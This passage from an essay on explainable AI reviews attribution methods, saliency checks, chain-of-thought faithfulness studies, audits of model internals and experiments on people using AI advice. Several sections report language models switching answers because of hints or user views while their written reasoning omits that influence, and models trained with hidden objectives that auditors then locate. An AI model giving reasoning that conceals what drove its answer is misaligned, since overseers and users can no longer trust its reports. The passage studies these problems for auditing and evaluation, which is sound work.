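The interaction accounts for 60 points (100 − 10 − 30), which SHAP splits equally. This is a reasonable way to divide the lost points, but the applicant may read it as advice. Suppose the pass mark is 560 and the applicant scores 500. Seeing −40 next to income, the applicant concludes that a better-paid job would raise the score to 540, which is still a refusal. But the job would also remove the interaction, raising the score to 570, which is enough for the loan.

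Lundberg and Lee prove that only SHAP's shares meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the right total, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof makes SHAP attractive to anyone who wants a principled method, but the conditions concern how to divide a total and don't guarantee that the shares answer an applicant's question.

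A model with twenty inputs has over a million sets of inputs to check, so software estimates the shares from samples, often by treating the inputs as independent. For a lender, that can mean running the model on applicants who could not exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years at the same address.

### Randomising the model

By 2018 there were many methods for explaining image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered. People often judged these methods by whether the maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a better test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the map after each step. A map that hardly changes once all the learned weights are gone can't be describing what the network learned.

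The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative pixels had already broken down.

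In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". The networks memorised these labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had based its answer on the digit's shape. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, also produced pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps. A doctor might be convinced by a map that outlines a tumour on a scan, even if the map had nothing to do with the model's diagnosis.

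The findings about particular methods are less certain than the general warning. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, even a poor map will probably highlight it. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. On these pictures, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced maps that looked different from those of a random network, so Guided Backpropagation passed. Passing either version of the test shows only that a map depends on the model, and researchers usually have no correct map to compare it with.

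### Six explanations of one prediction

Researchers can compare explanation methods with each other even when there is no correct answer to check them against. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

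Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models built from four datasets. For each pair of methods, their measures included how many of the most important inputs the two shared, and how many of those also had the same rank or the same sign. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. The methods also disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, described by twenty inputs, than about criminal defendants, described by seven. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two methods that score single pixels showed almost no correlation (0.001).

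It's tempting to conclude that most of these explanations must be false, but methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. We can see this by applying three of them to the first lender's formula and the applicant who scored 520:

| Method | Income | Years at address | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the effect of one more unit) | +2 | +5 | −40 |
| Gradient × input | +80 | +20 | −80 |
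| SHAP (compared with the average applicant) | −10 | −10 | −60 |

Every number in the table is correct. Income has a positive value in two rows because more income raises the score, and a negative value in the third because this applicant earns less than average. Krishna and colleagues would count that as a disagreement about sign. In their results, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and gradient × input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. But the two pairs disagreed with each other. The table helps explain this, because we would expect the pairs to disagree if they measure different things.

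This makes the disagreement less alarming for someone who knows exactly what each method measures. But when Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the person didn't know what to do. A lender with an interest in the outcome could also choose whichever explanation looks best.

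*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since two methods can make the same mistake. The training also changes the model to suit its explanations, and a developer willing to do that could consider an interpretable model instead.

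### What an attribution cannot tell us about the model

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more basic limit on using attributions to find out how a model would respond if an input changed, for example whether more income would raise the applicant's score. It applies to every method that meets two conditions. First, the shares it assigns to the inputs must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if the model adds up separate terms, one for each input, each input's share must depend only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

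The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the comparison cases lie outside that neighbourhood. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and to bend elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, but formulas that only add up weighted inputs do not.

Under these conditions, nobody can use the attribution alone to guarantee a better-than-random guess about how a model behaves near an applicant. Suppose we compare an applicant who earns 40 thousand with someone who earns 60 thousand, using a model whose only input is income. Model A gives 520 points at 40 thousand and adds 2 points for each extra thousand, so it reaches 560 at 60 thousand. Model B also gives 520 at 40 thousand, but it loses 2 points per thousand until it reaches 500 at 50 thousand, then gains 6 per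 thousand and reaches 560 at 60 thousand. SHAP gives income a share of 520 − 560 = −40 in both cases. A small raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts under model B, but the applicant can't tell from the share which model they face. The proof generalises this example by showing that, for any behaviour near the applicant, one can change the model's behaviour further away to give the attribution any value.

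Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to unusual models like model B, which few lenders would knowingly use. They show that even for a family of very simple curves, with one coefficient drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They changed the inputs, reran the networks, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the results. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method they tried clearly beat guessing.

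A better objection is that this is the wrong question to ask of SHAP. Our first applicant's income had a share of −10 even though more income would have raised the score, and there was nothing mysterious about that. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help people who use SHAP to answer that question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took shares near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results.

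Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again, many times if necessary. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Many lenders could manage that many runs. Ribeiro and colleagues produced a LIME explanation from 5,000 runs of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. But this kind of test requires first deciding which change matters, and that depends on who is asking. So the theorem supports the distrust of popular methods that is part of the machine learning view, but the proposed test has to start with the person asking, as the human-factors view does.

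*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs overlap heavily, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the result. The proof relies only on the fact that several models can fit the data about equally well while using different inputs. Suppose a lender records both annual income and monthly salary. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next a model that relies mostly on salary. A faithful ranking would change from one model to the next, so it can be stable only if it is incomplete and leaves the two inputs unranked. An applicant refused in March and again in June, after a routine model update, could therefore receive two different main reasons, each true of the model in use at the time.

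### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is much easier to read than a list of attributions, but it can be plausible without describing what led to the answer.

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its explanation credits the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the score as the fraction of switched answers whose explanations credit the hint.

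In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on twelve models, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases involving written hints, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference. Young judged the same texts in two ways. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted certain key phrases as acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

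| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion, probably because the reasoning often mentions the professor but then presents C as a conclusion reached on other grounds. Whether that counts as faithful depends partly on the definition, so a single percentage from such a test means little unless we know how the researchers judged the texts. Young also notes that the hints were unusually explicit, which may have raised the scores.

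What a reader learns also depends on which text they can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' reasoning with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a hint changed the result. The hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, and in neither text in 11.8%. A customer who sees only the final answer would therefore miss about two thirds of the hints, most of which a developer with access to the reasoning could find there.

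Hints planted in exam questions are very different from the influences a model may pick up from emails and records in a bank or hospital. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to those settings in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave fifteen models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's politics. Sometimes a summary stated the user's views, and sometimes the model had to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The material arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search of the user's files.

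Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's views recorded a decision to tailor them. In all fifteen models, it did so less often when the views were implicit, and also when they came through a tool rather than a message. Instructing the models to state how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of those this was mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common for messages. The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailoring. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer improved its detection slightly for messages but not measurably for tools. The written reasoning was therefore least informative in the situation that most resembles real use.

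In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make reasoning unfaithful, because any short text has to omit most of what happens inside a model. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. Mentions of the hint also rose to as much as 90% in some settings when models were allowed more computation. And a hint that the text never mentions can still act through it, by changing the steps that lead to the answer. This is a good defence of chains of thought as evidence for researchers, but a weaker defence of them as explanations for an applicant, who is unlikely to be satisfied with an account that omits the deciding factor, even if the rest is accurate.

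High scores can also be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model may mention every hint while other steps in its reasoning have no influence on the answer. Researchers can check those steps by removing or rewording them and seeing whether the answer changes.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* proposes a repair and proves that it scores perfectly on the hint test if the model always answers the same prompt the same way and a second model correctly recognises whether an explanation credits the hint. The second condition is demanding, because Young's two ways of judging gave 53.9% and 97.3% for the same set of professor cases.

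### Auditing a model's internals

If the written reasoning is unreliable, auditors can look at activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that, before a model had written any reasoning, simple detectors trained on activations could predict whether it would use a hint. The detectors did as well as a language model that read the full reasoning afterwards. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translate the activations of successive layers into words to locate where the written reasoning differs from the computation.

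In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanation tools help an auditor answer a specific question about a model. They first collected odd behaviours from real conversations. For example, when asked to explain a short program that picks a random whole number, Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts, although the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the program's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the mistake.

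The auditors in this study were AI models too. Each auditor read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers had already tried the edit, so they knew the answer. Some auditors could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words, but none of the tools improved their predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

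The same kinds of tools work better when there is something hidden to find. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Their search of the models' internals ranked the feature for the planted objective first in all six runs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a planted objective shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which an auditor can notice. The cause of an ordinary mistake, they suggest, is usually already in the prompt, so seeing it in the activations adds nothing.

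These audits serve developers, and regulators or outside auditors whom a developer allows to inspect the model. They can help someone deciding whether to release a model look for a hidden objective. They offer little to a loan applicant, who has no access to the activations and wants to know about one decision. The lender could investigate that decision by changing something in the application and running the model again, as Karvonen and colleagues did to establish the right answers. A full investigation of one behaviour cost them one or two dollars.

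### True explanations that do not help

These tests can expose a false explanation, but an explanation can pass them all and still be of little use, as MYCIN's explanations were to medical students. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they acknowledged this by limiting its explanations to a few inputs, even though that made the explanations somewhat less accurate. For the same reason, Sokol and Flach recommend in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2020) that developers report a method's technical properties separately from its usability, and disclose whether they validated it with users or only with synthetic tests.

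Even when the reader is a machine, an explanation's value can depend on which model reads it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models to help them predict the effect of changing the prompt. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they contained confident details that were often wrong. More faithful explanations would presumably have misled the strong models less, but the experiment doesn't show how much a person would gain from them. The second lender's applicant received exactly correct SHAP shares of −40 and −60, but might still have given up on a loan that a better-paid job would have secured.

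## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

The second lender's applicant might misread a true explanation once, but a loan officer who misreads explanations could repeat the mistake all day and harm other people. Researchers have therefore run many experiments on people in the officer's position, who get advice from an AI system and then make the decision themselves.

### What the experiments measure

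In the standard design, people do a task without help, with an AI system's advice, or with the advice and an explanation of it. The difference between the last two conditions shows what the explanation adds. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made it harder for an explanation to add anything by showing the AI's confidence alongside its advice. Most models can produce a confidence percentage anyway, so an explanation ought to offer something more.

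The obvious thing to measure is how often people decide correctly, but this can mislead. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications with the help of advice that is right 80 times, and that an explanation makes the officer more willing to accept it:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 80% | 50% | 64 + 10 = 74 |
| Advice with explanation | 90% | 70% | 72 + 6 = 78 |

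The explanation seems to help, but the officer now catches only 6 of the 20 errors instead of 10. An officer who accepted all the advice would have been right 80 times. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. Researchers hope to see appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues found that in each of eight earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI would have done better alone. In a test on fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% with explained advice, but the AI was right 87.0% of the time.

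An experiment can detect overreliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, so anything that made participants follow the advice more often would also have made them more accurate. In medicine, it can also be unclear which advice counts as wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* studied intensive-care doctors treating six simulated sepsis patients. The researchers first tested the cases on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of the advice as safe or unsafe.

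Researchers also have to measure satisfaction and understanding separately from decisions. They usually measure satisfaction with a questionnaire, and they can measure understanding by asking people to predict the model's output. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A hospital can't learn from those scores alone whether its doctors would make better diagnoses.

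### A readable model and an odd apartment

If a model is simple enough to read in full, nobody can blame a bad result on an unfaithful explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with such a model and 3,800 online participants. People estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from the model, a formula that added up weighted inputs. Everybody who had the model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two of those facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants saw its weights or a black box.

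In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could read the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

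The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to get wrong. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so giving a one-bedroom apartment three bathrooms instead of one raised the prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights had the information to notice this, yet they corrected the prediction less than people with the black box did. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the prediction by about the same amount, but those who could see the weights made worse estimates.

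The second experiment repeated the first with prices cut to typical American levels, and the results were much the same. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the people with the readable version were no longer worse at correcting it. The fourth experiment tested a possible reason by warning some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again did worse, but with it the difference essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload from the weights kept people from noticing that the apartment was odd.

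This result is a serious problem for the view that a readable model is enough to help people catch its errors. Participants could see the model's true weights, and the two-input version had very few of them. The result is weaker evidence about the experienced loan officer Rudin has in mind, because the participants were laypeople who were paid a flat fee and saw about two dozen apartments.

The readable model did help the researchers. They designed the odd apartments by reading the weights and noticing that the weight on bathrooms was too high, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The same weights helped people looking for a flaw in the model but hindered people trying to price an apartment, as the human-factors view would lead us to expect.

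### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that a person working with the AI had a chance of doing better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer reviews were positive, to do the same for book reviews, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. The explanations of its advice highlighted the supporting words or sentences in the reviews and gave short written arguments for its answers to the test questions.

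On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. In all the tasks, people with advice were more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone, and explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly offset each other. On the book reviews, explanations of the recommended answer improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot and participants, who received feedback after every review, had learned to distrust it.

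The researchers tried to fix the problem by showing people the case for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to go along with doubtful advice, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their decisions didn't significantly improve.

The researchers also replaced LIME's highlights with phrases that one of them had picked as the most convincing. These phrases had nothing to do with how the model worked, yet people were about as accurate with them as with LIME. If the machine learning view is right, an explanation derived from the model should have had some advantage. The result counts against that view, though not conclusively, because LIME's explanations are only approximately faithful to the model. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its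 confidence.

Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because they usually justify their answers without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The last column in the table is the plain average of the two before it:

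| Shown with the answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

The figures for wrong answers are so low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations again increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

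None of these explanations described how a model had reached its answer. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer was correct and why the incorrect answer was correct, and it produced an argument for each. Readers who judge an answer by the chatbot's argument have little protection against a system that can produce an argument for any answer. A link leads to evidence that the chatbot didn't write, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may open more links, which could explain some of the gap.

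Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions had arisen naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. If the effect is real, people do notice signs of error in an explanation, though they still accepted most of these wrong answers.

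### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice. Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and people do it when they expect it to be worthwhile. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' reasoning task could hardly do that, because reading the AI's argument took about as much effort as thinking about the question.

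To test this, the researchers ran five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the real one. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the error.

The first study varied the size of the maze. On a small 10 by 10 grid, highlighting the path made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could easily solve the maze themselves. On a 50 by 50 grid, it reduced overreliance, and people also chose the right exit more often. The researchers had registered their predictions about overreliance in advance, but the gain in accuracy came from an exploratory analysis. They had also predicted that highlighting would reduce overreliance in the medium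 maze, but it did not.

The second study gave some participants the same path in a form that was harder to use. They got written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. They relied on wrong advice more than people who saw the highlighted line, and no less than people who saw no explanation. The third study made the path easier to use by turning the line blue wherever it continued past a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though that is a very small group.

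In the fourth study, the researchers paid a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the advice is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right exit, checking earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the high rate and a fifth of a cent more at the low rate. As this reasoning predicts, people relied less on wrong advice when the bonus was larger. The fifth study measured how much money people thought the AI's help was worth. People valued explanations more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to follow.

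These studies are good evidence for the human-factors view because the researchers predicted where explanations would help and were mostly right. But a maze is an unusually favourable case. A path to the exit is a complete argument for the answer, and anyone can check each step by looking at the walls. The loan officer can't check a refusal this way, because no list of feature attributions shows whether the applicant would have repaid. The simulated AI also had no inner workings to report, so these studies concern the effort of checking an answer, not the value of understanding a model.

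### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 that funded research on both sides of this dispute. Most of its teams built explainable systems, while a team of psychologists that included Hoffman and Mueller studied what makes an explanation effective for its user.

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) review the programme's results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Both findings fit the maze experiments. Gunning and colleagues also conclude that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, which is the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found on two of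 their three tasks. The programme's teams built very different systems and tested them on different tasks, so these conclusions are better read as a summary of what worked in some cases than as general rules.

A team at Oregon State University changed what people did with the explanations. It adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what they expected from an exercise, what happened and why. In the AI version, people watch a system play a strategy game and stop regularly to answer a fixed series of similar questions. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this routine in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. People who followed it found significantly more of the system's faults than people who didn't, and were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular fault.

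This resembles Clancey's idea of asking students to find the cases that defeat MYCIN. It suggests that organisations could get more out of explanations by giving people a method for using them. However, the participants assessed a system at their own pace, and a loan officer with a queue of applications may not have time for a review of each one.

### Clinicians and ward managers

Online workers have little expertise and little at stake, so professionals might make better use of explanations. The review of medical imaging studies describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map made with SmoothGrad. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The three conditions came in sequence, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

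In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients who had suddenly developed serious breathing problems. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which treated an age of 80 or more as a sign of pneumonia, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

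Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the biased models came with heat maps, which could have exposed the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. That drop was about 2 points smaller than without the maps, but the difference was not significant. The maps may have helped slightly, but far less than a hospital would need if it relied on explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

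Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded where sixteen employees of a German hospital looked while using a prototype that suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. Twelve of the employees were ward managers or their assistants. Each person saw six suggestions without explanations and six with short ones, typically something like "reduction of overstaffing". These explanations were faithful because they named whichever goal the change served most in the program's own calculation.

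Participants generally spoke well of the explanations, but accepted almost the same number of suggestions with them (4.50 out of six) as without them (4.44). Their confidence in their decisions hardly changed either. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked at the explanations. The typical participant's share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The researchers suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That would be a benefit if the suggestions were good, but people who check the plan less could also miss mistakes.

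The study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. It also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the managers accepted the ones they should have. It does show that a favourable opinion is a poor guide to behaviour. A hospital that only surveyed these managers might have concluded that the explanations were a success.

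### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

These results may arise because people only glance at an explanation and take it as evidence that the system is competent. Alternatively, the explanation may contain no sign of the error, so even a careful reader would miss it.

Our first lender's formula shows how the second can happen. Suppose two applicants each have a score of 520 and the same shares of −10, −10 and −60. One is careless with money and would default. The other missed both payments in the month when their employer collapsed, and would repay. The lender refuses both, which is a mistake only for the second applicant. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but they are identical, so the officer can't tell from them which refusal is the mistake.

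The comparison between highlighted and written paths in the mazes is the clearest evidence for the first reading. Both versions contained the same information, including the step through the wall, but people caught more errors when the information was easier to use. The effect of the larger bonus also supports this reading, because the money changed people's willingness to check while the explanation stayed the same.

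The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also contained clues, at least for clinicians who knew what to look for, but these made little difference. It is hard to tell from the diagnoses alone whether the clinicians ignored the clues or saw them and failed to draw the conclusion. The nurse-scheduling study makes it doubtful that they simply didn't look, since its participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the suggestions when explanations were there. However, people can look at an explanation without checking it.

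*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second reading. The researchers asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement could not help anyone identify errors. People still followed the advice more when they saw that the conclusions agreed, while seeing them disagree did not change how much they followed it. These participants noticed the extra information and acted on it, but paying closer attention to it could not have helped them find the mistakes.

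People may also try to use helpful information but misread it. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's decisions, such as whether it would classify a wine as high or low quality. One kind of explanation showed how important each input was but not which way it had pushed the decision. One student concluded that a wine was of a particular type whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol, without considering how much of either the wine contained. Another tried to use the importance scores, found that they sometimes led to wrong answers, and gave up on them. When the explanation also showed the direction of each input's effect, all the students who saw it adopted the same sensible strategy of adding up the bars that represented the effects. Predicting a model's output only tests understanding, but the study shows that someone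 who ignores an explanation may have tried to use it first.

The readings are compatible, and readers not caring enough to pay attention is only part of the explanation. An explanation can expose an error if it contains a sign of the error and the reader can find and recognise that sign with an effort they are willing to make. A path through a maze meets both conditions. Kim and colleagues' contradictory explanations met them for some readers. An exact list of feature attributions for a loan decision can fail the first condition, and then better design or training won't help. More faithful methods won't help either if the model made the error because it lacked information.

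### Knowing when to hand over a decision

Explanations might still be useful to people who can't use them to spot errors. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested whether explanations help people judge their own ability. In the first of its two experiments, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four apartments. For each apartment, they chose whether their own prediction or an AI's would count, without seeing the AI's prediction. Beforehand, one group saw charts made with SHAP that showed how each input, such as living space, generally affected the AI's predictions. The other group saw no explanation.

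The agents were overconfident. Without the charts, they expected to get within 10% of the asking price 54.2% of the time, but did so only 10.8% of the time. Agents who had seen the charts expected to succeed 43.7% of the time and did so 14.4% of the time. The gap between confidence and performance shrank from about 43 percentage points to 29. About three quarters of that reduction came from lower confidence, and their predictions did not improve significantly. The agents' opinion of the AI's accuracy didn't change significantly either.

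The charts also led people to delegate more often and more effectively. A second experiment tested whether the findings held in another field by having 200 finance and insurance professionals predict whether borrowers would repay loans. The effects appeared mainly when the charts revealed that the AI's logic differed from the participant's own. For instance, a loan officer who learns that the model gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client may start to question their own judgement of new clients.

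This result is more encouraging than most, and it comes from professionals working on tasks close to their jobs. But it depends on how confident they were at the start. The agents were so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their confidence would have made it more accurate, even an explanation of a bad model. An officer who already underrates their own judgment could lose confidence for no good reason and leave decisions to the AI that they would have made better themselves.

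## What the pooled experiments show

Experiments on AI advice that comes with explanations have produced conflicting results, and many were so small that chance could explain some of the disagreement. A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on one scale and averages them, which gives a more precise estimate of how much explanations help and a measure of how much their effect varies between experiments.

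### How to read a pooled result

The usual scale is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in which people judged from pictures whether meals were high in fat. People given AI advice with explanations were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 68% for people given the advice alone. The standard deviation was about 12 points, so the effect was 6/12, or 0.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

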